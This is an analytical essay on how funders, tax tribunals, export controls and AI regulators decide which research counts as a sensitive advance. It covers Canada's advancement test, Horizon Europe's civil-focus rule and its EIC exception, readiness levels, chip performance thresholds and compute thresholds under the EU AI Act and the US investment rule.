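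A Canadian case from the same year shows what such evidence can look like. DAZZM Inc. was building a platform for corporate IT departments out of four well-known programming tools. The tools worked individually but processed data too slowly together, and the published remedies didn't help. The developers tested their own ideas one after another and never fully solved the problem. The Canada Revenue Agency rejected most of the company's claim. Ryan's *Court Case Clarifies SR&ED Eligibility Criteria for IT Development Projects* (2025) reports that the Tax Court allowed the full claim, about $270,000 of spending, and treated the failed attempts as an advance because they showed which solutions didn't work. The results seem unlikely to interest a foreign army, so a funder that borrowed this test would still need a list of sensitive technologies.

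The British tribunal considered AI again in May 2026, in *Beer Express Ltd v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026). A drinks wholesaler had claimed about £490,000 in tax credits for four projects, two of which were about beer. Of the other two, one used AI to forecast demand and keep the right amount of stock, and the other produced an ordering website and software for deliveries and stock.

The company's owner was a truthful witness, but he wasn't a software expert and couldn't say whether the forecasting software was "any better than the next guy". Its developer didn't give evidence. A firm of advisers had written the claim and then apparently disappeared. The tribunal gave the advisers' reports no weight and dismissed the appeal, partly because nobody had set out the baseline of existing knowledge for any of the projects. It had taken a similar view in *Flame Tree Publishing Limited v The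 Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), where a publisher's witnesses on a software project weren't software professionals.

So the tribunal found that the wholesaler hadn't proved its AI was more than routine, not that the AI was routine. Tribunals decide some cases without assessing the technology. Realbuzz, an online company for runners, won in 2025 because HMRC had reopened its tax affairs too late (RPC, *Tribunal allows taxpayer's R&D appeal*, 2025). The First-tier Tribunal's decisions don't bind later tribunals, and the DAZZM ruling sets no precedent because the court used an informal procedure.

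### An advance on what?

The tax rules at least specify a baseline, but it differs by country. Britain uses publicly available knowledge and capability, plus whatever a competent professional could readily deduce from it. Canada's tax agency combines what is reasonably available in public with what the company itself knows. Neither government had any reason to consider a rival state's capabilities, the baseline that matters most to a security screener.

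The choice can reverse the verdict on a project. Suppose the image-recognition team already has a private prototype that finds 85 out of 100 small objects in a standard set of poor photographs, and it applies for money to finish and publish the method. These figures are invented.

| Baseline | Best result so far | Is 85 an advance? | Can the funder check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge | 80 | Yes | Yes, with a specialist's help |
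| What the team knows | 85 | No | Only by relying on the team |
| Best system anywhere, in a company that hasn't released it | 90 | No | No |
| What a rival army can do | 70 | Yes | Rarely |

The team's own knowledge is a bad baseline for screening, because screeners would exempt experts who publish what they have already worked out in private and flag beginners who are learning what is already widely known.

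The rival's capability is the baseline that best fits the security concern, but applicants can't know it, and an intelligence service that does is unlikely to disclose it on a grant form. This baseline would also cover projects that the others exempt. In the example, the rival army's system finds only 70 objects, although its engineers can read about a method that finds 80. Such a gap can easily arise because papers leave out much of the practical know-how needed to make a method work. A visiting engineer who helped a university team reproduce the published method could take that know-how home, even though the project didn't advance the technology.

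Public knowledge is probably still the best baseline for a form that thousands of researchers have to fill in, because they can check what is public. A funder that chooses this baseline should admit that it will miss the case of the visiting engineer.

### When the state of the art is secret

Public knowledge is a less obvious baseline when the best systems are private. AI companies use some of their models internally before releasing them, and often keep their training methods secret even after release. A university reviewer can therefore identify the best published method but can't tell how far ahead the companies are.

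Under the British guidelines, someone who works to achieve an advance that a company has already made can still be doing R&D if the details aren't readily available, as with a trade secret. The same applies when everyone knows that the advance exists but not how to make it. So a university team can be seeking an advance when it tries to reproduce the abilities of a secret model, or of one that anybody can rent online but whose maker hasn't explained how it was made.

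This rule also works well for security screening, even when a foreign army can rent the model. An army that rents the model doesn't learn how to build one without the company's limits, but it could learn that from a published method.

Deciding when to judge novelty is harder. Suppose the company in the example publishes its model and method six months into the grant. The university's 85 is now well below the public record of 90, and a researcher with a tie to a foreign institute could learn more by reading the company's paper than by joining the team. The OECD manual excludes work on software advances that were publicly available before the work began, so it judges novelty from the start of a project. This suits a grant form because later releases don't change the answer. But the funder may then keep restricting a project after the reason for the restrictions has gone. A threshold based on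 computing power wouldn't require a judgement about novelty, but it would still need updating.

### Opposite incentives

Companies that apply for tax relief have a financial incentive to claim an advance. HMRC estimated that error and fraud made up 17.6% of the cost of its R&D reliefs, or £1.34 billion, according to Kingsley Napley's *Get Onbord Limited* (2024). Beer Express made its claim after an advisory firm approached the owner and suggested that the work might qualify. The firm took its fee out of the refund. Tax officials therefore have good reason to doubt claims of novelty, and the law puts the burden of proof on the company.

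A grant applicant may gain by denying an advance, because under the STRAC Policy a team that reports one can lose any member who has a tie to a named institution. An applicant who has read the tax cases could describe the work as routine adaptation of existing tools, and nobody would have a financial reason to overstate the advance.

A funder therefore can't simply copy the tax rules. Vague claims fail in a tax tribunal because the company has to prove its advance. If a funder also treated every project as routine until proved otherwise, the vaguest applications would be the easiest to exempt. The funder should instead ask applicants who want the exemption to name the existing tool, describe what they will change, and explain why a competent professional would find the change routine, which the seabird team could do in three sentences.

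Reviewers of scientific merit reward novelty, so grant applicants have a reason to claim it elsewhere in the same application. The seabird team can consistently promise new knowledge about guillemots without claiming anything new about computer vision. The image-recognition team would have to tell the merit reviewers that its method beats every published one while telling the security screeners that it is routine.

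## The European test of civilian purpose

The image-recognition team would have no reason to play down the novelty of its method in an application to Horizon Europe. The programme, which runs from 2021 to 2027, generally funds only work with an "exclusive focus on civil applications". An entirely new method meets that condition as long as the team shows that it is developing the method for civilian use.

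### The objective decides

In 2018 the European Commission proposed a looser rule, under which Horizon Europe would focus on civil applications, but not exclusively. The European Parliament and the national governments made the focus exclusive, according to the Commission's *On options for enhancing support for research and development* (2024), a white paper on dual-use funding. The European Defence Fund pays only for defence applications, so neither programme covered projects aimed at both civil and defence uses.

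The previous programme, Horizon 2020, had the same rule, and the European Commission's *Explanatory note on "exclusive focus on civil applications"* explained to applicants how to recognise a civil focus. Reviewers have to look at the project's objective, because neither the participants nor the subject determines whether a project qualifies. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and its Swedish and Norwegian counterparts have all joined EU projects under a civil-only rule, and earlier programmes funded research on explosives when the aim was civilian.

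A project may even develop or improve a dual-use technology, as long as the research is "fully motivated by, and limited to civil applications". A team that wants to help mountain rescuers has a civil motive, but its work is no longer limited to civil applications if it adds even one trial in which soldiers look for enemy positions. The white paper also states that a proposal shouldn't get Horizon Europe money once it includes a defence application.

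### What applicants declare

Horizon Europe applicants confirm that their research focuses exclusively on civil applications and that they will obtain any export licences it needs. According to the European Commission's guidance, scientific reviewers check the civil focus when they assess the proposal, and officials can check compliance again during the project.

Horizon Europe co-funds Eurostars, a scheme for innovative small companies, and the scheme's forms show how this test fits with the other checks. Eureka's *How to perform your Ethics Self-Assessment* (2026) has separate headings for three matters that are easy to confuse.

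| Heading | What the applicant must work out | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Whether the project develops, produces or uses items under export control | If yes, the applicant must get any licences the law requires |
| Exclusive focus on civil applications | Whether the project has a purely civilian purpose | If no, the application is ineligible |
| Misuse of results | Whether someone could use the results unethically, for example for crime or terrorism | If yes, the applicant must assess the risk and explain how to prevent misuse |

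A company can therefore declare that its product is dual-use, that criminals might misuse it, and that its project is exclusively civil, and still get a grant.

Independent ethics experts then review every Eurostars application that reaches the evaluation panel. They can set requirements for the company to meet before or after the project starts. If the project wins funding, the self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement, so a company that promised to publish only part of its results may have to keep that promise.

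Some of the ethics questions go well beyond the project's purpose and address its possible consequences. Applicants who work with AI must consider whether their system could have harmful social effects, such as mass surveillance, through its intended applications or through "plausible alternative uses". If it could, they must justify the need for the technology and describe their safeguards. Under the misuse heading, applicants must also consider publicly available tools that could expose security flaws in critical sectors such as energy or finance. A team that builds a free program for finding weaknesses in hospital software would have to discuss this risk even though its purpose is plainly civilian. A bad answer to these questions leads to conditions more often than to automatic exclusion.

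### One project, two answers

Suppose the image-recognition team applies for money to find lost hikers in drone footage. Its partners are a mountain-rescue service and a company that earns most of its income from military drones.

A European reviewer would start with the project's objective, which is civilian, and then look at what each partner will do. If the drone company only adapts an aircraft to carry the rescue camera, its other business doesn't matter and the project passes the purpose test.

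Because the project aims to improve computer vision, one team member's tie to a listed organisation would make the application ineligible under Canada's advancement test, even though the project's purpose is rescue.

The two tests can also give the reverse answers. Suppose a navy pays the seabird team to run its downloaded recogniser on photographs of a rival's harbour and count the warships. The purpose test excludes this project because it serves a military end, while the advancement test exempts it because nobody learns anything new about computer vision. The task, not the navy's involvement, disqualifies the project in Europe. The Commission's guidance mentions that navies also do search and rescue, so the same navy could join an EU project that uses the recogniser to spot capsized boats.

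Each test misses what the other is meant to catch. A researcher from a foreign military institute could learn a great deal from the hiker project, and the purpose test wouldn't prevent it. Under the advancement test, a civilian research budget could still pay for the warship count.

### Declared intentions and reusable results

The applicant writes the objective, and reviewers have little to check it against. They can notice a contradiction, such as a rescue project that plans to test its camera on tanks, but they can't see a plan that the applicant has left out.

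Even an honest declaration of civil focus can be uninformative. In basic research, the team often doesn't know what the results will be good for, and the Commission's white paper calls such work "application agnostic". A mathematician can truthfully declare a civil focus for a theorem about neural networks, but the declaration contains almost no information about how the theorem will be used.

Applicants who disclose their military ambitions can also do worse than those who don't. Suppose two start-ups propose the same camera for rescue drones, and both hope to sell it to armies one day. If only one mentions the military market in its proposal, then under the strict reading of the rule, only that start-up has included a defence application.

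The results remain usable after the project ends, and the EU wants defence companies to use them. The European Commission reported in the white paper that it and the European Defence Agency were systematically scanning the results of civil programmes for defence potential. The European Defence Fund also runs "spin-in" calls, which help bring civil technology into defence. Since 2023 a Horizon Europe scheme has accepted proposals that build on defence research, if they target only civil applications.

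The rule is therefore better understood as a limit on what the civil research budget pays for. It can't keep a technology away from armies, and the EU doesn't use it for that. If an army wants the hiker-finding method, the money to adapt it has to come from elsewhere. How much that matters depends on the cost of adaptation. Turning a civilian aircraft into a military one is expensive, but retraining an image recogniser on pictures of tanks may take only an afternoon.

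New Zealand's Endeavour Fund, the country's largest contestable research fund, would require applicants in its 2022 round to identify potentially sensitive uses of their research, including military uses for the first time, Research Professional News reported. An official said the fund asks "researchers to consider the full use" of their work in order to limit direct or indirect harm. Under this rule, the hiker team would have to disclose that soldiers could use its method, whatever the team intended. This avoids the problem of the discreet start-up, but only if applicants trust the fund not to reject them for a frank answer.

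### The dispute over Israeli firms

The difference between intended and possible use became a political issue in Israel's case. Israeli companies and universities can apply to Horizon Europe because Israel takes part as an associated country, under an agreement with the EU. Critics objected to grants for Israeli firms with military business. The Commission replied that Horizon Europe projects focus exclusively on civil applications.

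In July 2025 the Commission proposed to suspend part of Israel's participation in Horizon Europe, after an EU review found indications that Israel was breaching the human-rights clause of its association agreement. The suspension would have applied to the Accelerator, the European Innovation Council (EIC) scheme for start-ups. The Commission noted that these companies work on technologies with potential dual-use applications, such as drones, cybersecurity and AI. Israeli universities could have stayed in collaborative projects. The proposal needed a qualified majority of member states and did not have one when their ambassadors first discussed it that month.

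A parliamentary question then contrasted the assurance with the proposal. If the projects were exclusively civil, their dual-use potential hardly seemed a reason to suspend anyone.

On the Commission's reading, a project can have both an exclusively civil focus and dual-use potential, because its focus is what the team is working towards and its potential is what other people might do with the results. The white paper had described the Accelerator 18 months earlier as having supported drones, cybersecurity and AI with dual-use potential and an exclusively civil focus. The suspension was also a response to Israel's conduct in Gaza, so the Commission didn't need to find that any company had broken the rule.

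The critics believe the Commission had conceded their point. They wanted to know whether EU money was helping the Israeli military, but the Commission's assurance was about the objectives of projects. To put pressure on Israel, the Commission picked a scheme whose results an army might well want.

The critics are right that the assurance doesn't answer their question, because a company can meet a civilian objective and later sell the result to an army. But the proposal doesn't prove that any company did so. To find out, the Commission would have to follow the technology after the grant ends, which the civil-focus rule doesn't require.

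### Paying for dual-use work on purpose

By then the EU was already reconsidering the rule for its own companies. The 2024 white paper set out three options. The first was to keep the law as it was and make better use of results, for example by tagging projects with dual-use potential. The second was to replace "exclusive focus" with "focus" in selected parts of the next programme. Funders would no longer have to reject excellent proposals because of a military application, but civilian researchers might be reluctant to join those parts. The third was a separate fund for dual-use research, with a clearly defined budget. The Commission expected this to add complexity. It also thought very few products could be designed for both military and civilian markets from the start, because their requirements usually differ.

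Research ministers supported dual-use projects in September 2025, with conditions. According to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*, Slovakia's representative wanted stronger protection for research data and robust ethical guidelines. Romania's representative wanted contracts to specify who obtains export licences and to separate classified from unclassified work. Lithuania's minister wanted simpler procedures and suggested using a smaller change to the current programme as a pilot.

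That smaller change became law in December 2025. The European Parliament passed it by 519 votes to 119, with 25 abstentions, according to Reporter.gr's *ReArm Europe*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) describes it as a "targeted exception" to the civil-focus rule. The Accelerator may now support potential dual-use applications "while advancing civilian application use", and a related scheme for growing companies may support critical defence technologies. The rest of Horizon Europe keeps its exclusive focus on civil applications. The Commission has to monitor how the EIC uses the exception.

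The EIC began applying the exception on 17 June 2026. The European Innovation Council (2026) and ufsn.dk's *Dual-use and defence technologies*, a Danish guidance page, give these sums:

| Scheme | What it supports | Money for each company |
|---|---|---|
| EIC Accelerator | Civilian or dual-use innovation | Grant of up to €2.5 million and equity of up to €10 million |
| EIC STEP Scale Up | Growing companies with civilian or dual-use technology | Equity of €10–30 million |
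| EIC STEP Scale Up Defence | Growing companies with critical defence technology, such as missile defence and drones | Equity of €10–30 million, from a total of €100 million |

The defence call closed on 28 October 2026, and the EIC expects to announce the results in early 2027.

The EIC also defines dual-use more narrowly than export officials do. The company needs a credible market among both civilian and military customers, so a technology doesn't qualify just because an army could use it. A start-up that once had to keep its military customers out of the proposal can now include them in its business case.

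Euresearch's *EIC Opens to Dual-Use and Defence Technologies* explains to Swiss companies that applicants may still submit civilian-only proposals to the Accelerator. Most applicants therefore gain little by misdescribing their plans. A company with foreign owners might be an exception, because the Commission may restrict who can take part in dual-use work, and the company could avoid the restriction by calling its project civilian.

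For defence technology, the restrictions on participants are already strict. Only companies in the EU, Ukraine, or the associated countries of the European Economic Area can apply. If owners elsewhere control the company, its host government must approve guarantees that the funding won't harm European security. Companies based in Switzerland or Israel can't take part. The EU no longer asks what the work is for, so it relies more on who does it and who owns the company. This brings it closer to the affiliation half of Canada's policy, although the European limits also exclude friendly countries.

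### The case for opening and the case against

The argument for opening the EIC is mainly about money and security. Small defence companies find it harder to raise finance than companies in other sectors, according to the regulation, and the European Defence Fund is too slow and inflexible to help them all in time. "We see a major gap in the market," said Keith Sequeira, an EIC official, in Science|Business' *The EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence technologies*. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, argues that the EIC exists to take risks and should do so with technologies that keep Europe safe. Rihard Kols, who steered the law through Parliament, said it makes smarter use of existing programmes and needs no new budget.

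Other supporters want to go beyond the EIC. Kristina Kallas, Estonia's minister, told her colleagues that Europe already has an innovation gap and "should not add a defence research gap on top of it". The European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) describes a forthcoming publication that recommends the EU consider prioritising dual-use technologies in its next long-term budget.

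René Repasi, a member of the European Parliament who is helping to negotiate the next programme, argues that dual use undermines the promised increase in its budget, according to a headline in Science|Business. Presumably he means that some of the new money would go to work that a defence budget would otherwise have to fund, leaving less for civilian research. Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of ‘Horizon Europe’ 2028-2034 proposal* reports that other members raised concerns about dual use when Zaharieva presented the programme to them.

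Some ministers who accepted dual-use projects were still uneasy. Austria's Eva-Maria Holzleitner called for caution and wanted research on conflict prevention and peacekeeping to be a strong part of the programme. Slovakia's Ján Hrinko warned that dual-use projects could attract foreign threats. Luxembourg's Georges Jacoby said citizens must keep their confidence in European research.

The financial argument is strong for the EIC, because no other EU programme could buy shares directly in defence companies. It is much weaker for university research, which doesn't need shareholders. A better argument there is the white paper's point that the programme has to turn away excellent proposals, but the Commission didn't estimate how many. If it turns away only a few each year, new security rules for whole sections of the programme would be hard to justify.

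### The programme for 2028 to 2034

The Commission has proposed €175 billion for the next Horizon Europe, almost double the current budget, and wants it to include defence projects. National governments agreed a position on 26 June 2026, but it is partial because they haven't agreed on the money. According to The Brussels Times, they want to build support for dual-use projects into the programme's second pillar, "Competitiveness and Society", from the outset. They would let the European Innovation Council (EIC) give limited support to defence-related applications, with additional checks. Their text also allows limits on who can take part, in proportion to the risk.

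In the European Parliament, the industry and research committee adopted its position on 10 November 2026 by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. It wants to raise the budget to €200 billion and protect the independence of the EIC. The Brussels Times' account of the vote doesn't mention dual-use research, but the committee also wants a specific programme for defence research within the European Competitiveness Fund, a proposed fund for industry. *MEPs back €30b budget increase*, in the Brussels Times, reports that this programme would include early-stage research, finance for defence start-ups and collaborative applied research. If it goes ahead, there will be less reason to fund purely military work from Horizon Europe, though projects with both civilian and military uses will still need funding.

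Parliament's defence committee had already called in March for strict rules on dual-use work to exclude hostile countries, strategic competitors, and countries that breach good-neighbourly relations, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ օրենսդիրները նպատակ ունեն խոչընդոտել «թշնամական» երկրների մասնակցությունը Horizon պաշտպանական նախագծերին* (2026), an Armenian report based on Euractiv's coverage. Costas Mavrides, the Cypriot member who drafted the committee's opinion, said it was aimed at Turkey in particular. Some delegations wanted to keep participation possible for Turkey and other outside countries. As with Israel, the argument was about which countries to trust with the technology, and showing a civilian purpose wouldn't resolve it.

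The full Parliament approved negotiating mandates for Horizon Europe and six other programmes on 25 November 2026. Mediafax's *Șapte programe de finanțare din viitorul buget al UE intră în negocieri* explains that the vote allows talks with the national governments to begin but doesn't give final approval to the programmes or their budgets. The member states must also agree unanimously on the overall EU budget. The exception for the EIC applies only in the current budget period, so the negotiators have until January 2028 to decide how much of the civil-focus rule to keep.

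## Lines drawn by maturity, performance and computing power

If the next Horizon Europe drops part of its civil-focus rule, many universities want replacement limits. The Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities has proposed one based on technological maturity. It wants minimal restrictions at TRL 1 to 3, where researchers establish principles and prove concepts, and dual-use calls aimed mainly at higher levels. According to ERA Portal Austria's *The Guild urges safeguards as FP10 opens to dual-use research* (2026), the Guild hopes this will protect academic freedom and open science. It would also exclude all defence research from the programme.

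Under such a rule, a screener only has to place a project on a scale, not judge whether it is an advance. Export officials and AI regulators use performance figures and amounts of computation in a similar way. Their rules are mostly easier to apply than Canada's, but they sort projects very differently.

### Exemptions for early research

European export law requires a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad, but it exempts basic scientific research, meaning research "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warned in a 2026 analysis that the term is still not applied clearly and consistently. Official guidance suggests technology readiness levels (TRLs) as one aid, and research at TRL 1 and 2 is exempt in most cases. Aalto University's advice to its staff, for example, leaves TRL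 3 and 4 to be decided case by case. The Guild would extend light treatment to all of TRL 3, but its proposal concerns research funding, not export licences.

The United States has a different exemption in its Export Administration Regulations, which exclude technology and software that come out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The research must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share, and the team must not have accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A fairly applied project can therefore qualify if the team is free to publish, and even a theorem can lose the exemption if a sponsor has the right to keep it secret. The exemption covers only what the research produces, so a controlled chip design that a company lends to the laboratory is still controlled.

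The image-recognition team could get different answers under the two laws. Its aim of finding small objects in poor photographs is practical, so a European official might decide that the work isn't basic research, even at an early stage. In the United States, the team would probably be exempt because it plans to publish.

Both exemptions depend on facts that may change during a project, and the European one requires a prediction as well. *Response to European Commission Consultation on Support for Dual Use Technology Development* (2024), from ALLEA, the federation of European academies, points out that researchers already struggle when funders ask them to label a project basic or applied before it starts. Assigning a TRL presents the same difficulty if the funder wants to know the level the project will reach, not just the level at which it starts.

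Universities also disagree about whether maturity is the right scale. The European University Association (EUA) warned that industry might monopolise dual-use calls if these focused on high TRLs, because some research organisations are less able to join such projects. This is a serious objection to the Guild's plan, which would protect early research but could leave universities with little dual-use money. CESAER (2026), an association of universities of science and technology, would instead set controls by "defence proximity". Civil research far from defence would be unrestricted, work in the middle would have selective controls, and defence research would have full security safeguards. That would deal better with a weapons project at TRL 1, but somebody would have to judge how close each project is to defence, which is the kind of judgement a TRL rule is supposed to avoid.

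### Where maturity and advancement disagree

A maturity rule and an advancement test can give opposite answers to the same applicant. The levels below are rough estimates.

| Project | TRL | Light restrictions up to TRL 3 | Canada's advancement test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem about why neural networks learn | 1 | Lightly restricted | Caught |
| A new image-recognition method, validated in a laboratory | 4 | Open to further restrictions | Caught |
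| A downloaded recogniser, fitted to a patrol boat and tried at sea | 7 | Open to further restrictions | Exempt if the team only uses the recogniser |

The theorem and the patrol boat show the conflict most clearly. Canada's policy applies to the theorem, but a maturity rule would leave it almost unrestricted because nobody can use it yet. The patrol boat doesn't advance computer vision, but it is nearly ready for a navy to use.

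Which rule makes more sense depends on how long it takes to turn an idea into a product. A new principle for a jet engine needs years of engineering before it flies, so a government has time to impose controls later. In software, a team can publish a training method at TRL 3, and other people can build it into a working system within weeks. Light controls on early-stage work are therefore riskier for AI than for most engineering.

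Funding can also make low maturity a less reliable sign of low risk. SIPRI examined *dual-use by design* research, in which the team considers and enables both civilian and military uses from the outset. The team may already have a range of military uses in mind at TRL 1, so the low TRL is weaker evidence that the project deserves an exemption. SIPRI wants governments to clarify when the basic-research exemption applies to this kind of work.

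### Performance levels in export lists

Export lists often draw their lines with a performance figure. Entry 3A090.a on the American list, for example, covers advanced computing chips of the kind that companies use to train AI. In the version that the US Commerce Department adopted in October 2023, the main measure is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and the entry covers chips that score 4,800 or more. A chip that does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,992 and is covered. One that does 250 trillion scores 4,000 and falls below the main threshold, although a second threshold, based on performance relative to the chip's area, covers some of these weaker chips too.

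The list also controls technology, which in export law means the know-how for developing or producing an item. For a listed chip, the control covers only know-how that is "required", meaning specifically responsible for reaching or extending the controlled performance. If a new arrangement of circuits takes the chip past 4,800, the design of that arrangement is required technology. The instructions for a routine test that engineers run on every chip are not required technology, even though every factory needs them.

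This entry does not control know-how that can only produce chips below the threshold. But a controlled circuit design stays controlled when an engineer puts it into a weaker chip, because required technology remains under control even when someone uses it for an unlisted product.

Novelty doesn't affect these controls. An engineer who copies an old, unpublished design for a chip that scores 6,000 is handling controlled technology, while one who designs an innovative low-power chip that scores 1,000 may need no licence. An advancement test would roughly reverse these results.

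A grant screener would find this method hard to copy for most AI research, because it isn't obvious what performance figure to use. A funder could screen any recogniser that finds more than 85 out of 100 small objects, but the score depends on the photographs. A team could keep the same recogniser below that threshold by reporting its result on a harder set.

### What SIPRI expects for universities

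Performance thresholds also leave gaps that matter more as universities take on more military work. SIPRI argues that governments should consider adding to their control lists any know-how and items from "dual-use by design" research that have potential military uses but fall below current export-control thresholds. It expects such research to move into new fields that the lists do not yet fully cover.

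SIPRI's main concern is that more organisations will develop knowledge of military value, which gives hostile states and other groups more places to obtain it. It also worries that buyers could use technology such as facial recognition and AI-enabled computer vision to violate human rights. The risk comes partly from a change in who does military research. In Europe, a limited group of universities and institutes has traditionally done it, separately from civilian science. Most German universities have *civil clauses*, commitments to do research only for peaceful purposes, but these are under pressure. According to SIPRI, a court in Bavaria concluded in March 2026 that the state couldn't oblige universities to cooperate with the military, but could forbid them to have civil clauses.

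A university can break export law without shipping anything, since emailing a design counts as an export. Yet universities differ widely in whether they have an internal compliance programme, a set of procedures for checking exports. Start-ups founded by researchers are even harder for the authorities to reach, because there are many of them and not all stay attached to a university.

Funders add to the confusion. SIPRI found that agencies which used to fund mainly civilian research know less about export controls than about research security in general, and their application forms may give applicants no specific guidance. The word "dual-use" makes this worse because a project funded under a dual-use call doesn't automatically fall under export control, while a purely civilian project may. According to ERA Portal Austria's *LERU requests safeguards for dual-use research in FP10* (2026), the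 League of European Research Universities wants the Commission to urgently explain how "research with dual-use potential" relates to the EU's export-control regulation.

SIPRI suggests that funders put specific export-control questions on their security forms, or make some grants conditional on a compliance programme. Adding questions seems cheap and sensible, but a compliance programme would suit a large university better than a start-up with four employees. Merging security and export-control checks also carries a danger, because, as SIPRI (2025) noted in an earlier paper, research security and export controls differ in their reasons, aims and scope. A team that needs no export licence may still be a security risk to a funder.

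### Counting the computation

AI regulators classify models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is easier to measure than their quality. The unit is the *floating-point operation* (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. The provider is usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. But many people train a finished model further, so the European Commission had to decide when they have changed it enough to become providers themselves. A grant screener faces a similar problem with a team that adapts someone else's model.

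Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification is judged to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's numerical indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

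The figure seems to be current. In May 2026 the European Commission still offered only the July 2025 text for download. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer official answers that cover modified models, but mentions no new figure.

A common estimate puts training at about six operations for each parameter and each token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. Take an invented model with 70 billion parameters that its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens:

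6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. One team might fine-tune the model on its own documents, while another might retrain it on a huge new collection of text.

| Work | Tokens | Operations | Share of original training | Provider by the one-third figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune | 30 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0002% | No |
| Heavy retraining | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes |

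The light fine-tune would have to be more than 160,000 times larger to reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below it, and the guidelines state that few current modifications are large enough.

If both rounds of training adjust the whole model, its size cancels out of the comparison. The team then becomes a provider when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the maker did, which here means more than 5 trillion. The Commission wanted this effect because a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would have been stricter on people who modify large models. Training a larger model on the same new data takes more computation.

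A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original model took has to use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. In the example, a third of 10²³ operations is enough to train on only about 80 billion tokens. A team that retrains the model on 200 billion tokens is therefore above the threshold if it can't find out how the maker trained the model, but the same retraining is well below the threshold if it can.

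The figure also applies only to those other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any further training by the original provider, however extensive, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. This distinction makes sense for deciding who has to keep the documents, because the provider is already responsible for them, but not for a security check, where a foreign army could learn as much from the provider's retraining as from anyone else's.

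The Commission again uses a threshold of 10²³ operations to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and lets the facts about a model override the threshold. A model that only sharpens images isn't general-purpose even at 10²⁴ operations, and the image-recognition team's method would be outside the definition for the same reason.

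The Commission changed this threshold after a public consultation. Its earlier list of examples included several models below 10²³, but academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained those only for research, and the Commission decided they didn't represent the models the law should cover. A research funder that adopted the threshold would be using a number chosen partly to exclude the people it funds.

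### Developing an AI system or customising one

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), which limits what Americans may invest in abroad, combines computation with other tests. It applies to companies that *develop* certain AI systems and have links to a country of concern, so far only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Depending on the system, an American investor must either report the deal or stay out of it.

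| What the company develops | Consequence for the investor |
|---|---|
| An AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations | Must report the investment |
| A system of any size intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Must report the investment |
| A system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if mainly on biological sequence data | May not invest |
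| A system of any size designed exclusively or intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | May not invest |

Developing a system means working on it at any stage before serial production, including "design or substantive modification". A company that builds a product on someone else's model counts as a developer only if it does such work on the model itself. Connecting a customer-service program to a rented model wouldn't be enough.

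National Law Review reports that commenters pointed out during the consultation that many technology firms use AI but don't develop it. The Treasury responded by emphasising that the rule applies only to developers, though it kept a broad definition of an AI system. It also added an exception for customising, configuring or fine-tuning another company's model strictly for internal, non-commercial use.

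Suppose a Chinese fishing company fine-tunes a model on its own records so that its staff can search them. The exception covers the company, which doesn't need to count computing operations. If the company sells the fine-tuned model to other firms, it loses the exception, and the investor has to ask whether the fine-tuning was a substantive modification. Under the European guidelines, the sale wouldn't make the company a provider, because the fine-tuning used too little computation.

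The exception also doesn't cover a company that uses a fine-tuned model to control its own robots, or one that fine-tunes a model for its own penetration tests, in which security staff try to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. The Treasury's distinction between developing and customising therefore also depends on what the customised system is for.

The American approach is closer to what a grant screener needs, because it allows for small modifications that matter. But it again requires the judgement that a number was meant to replace, because the rule sets no size for a "substantive" modification. Two lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a fine-tune that greatly improves a model at one task qualifies.

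### What numbers gain and lose

A big advantage of a numerical threshold is that applicants can predict the result. The British tax tribunal relied on an expert to decide whether Get Onbord's software was an advance. An official with no training in AI could apply the one-third figure using simple arithmetic, a second official would get the same result, and an applicant who disagreed could check the calculation. The Commission chose computation partly for this predictability, because many small companies have to work out whether the law applies to them.

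A TRL is less objective than it looks, because somebody has to assign the number, and an applicant who wants light screening can describe an early prototype as a proof of concept.

People can also adjust their work to stay outside a measurable line. A company can stop retraining a model at 32% of the original computation, just under the one-third threshold. Two companies can retrain it one after the other, each using a fifth of the original computation, and the threshold as written doesn't add their work together. The American investment rule covers supercomputers that can do 100 quadrillion high-precision operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a small sports hall. A builder who spread the same machine through a larger space could argue that it falls outside the definition.

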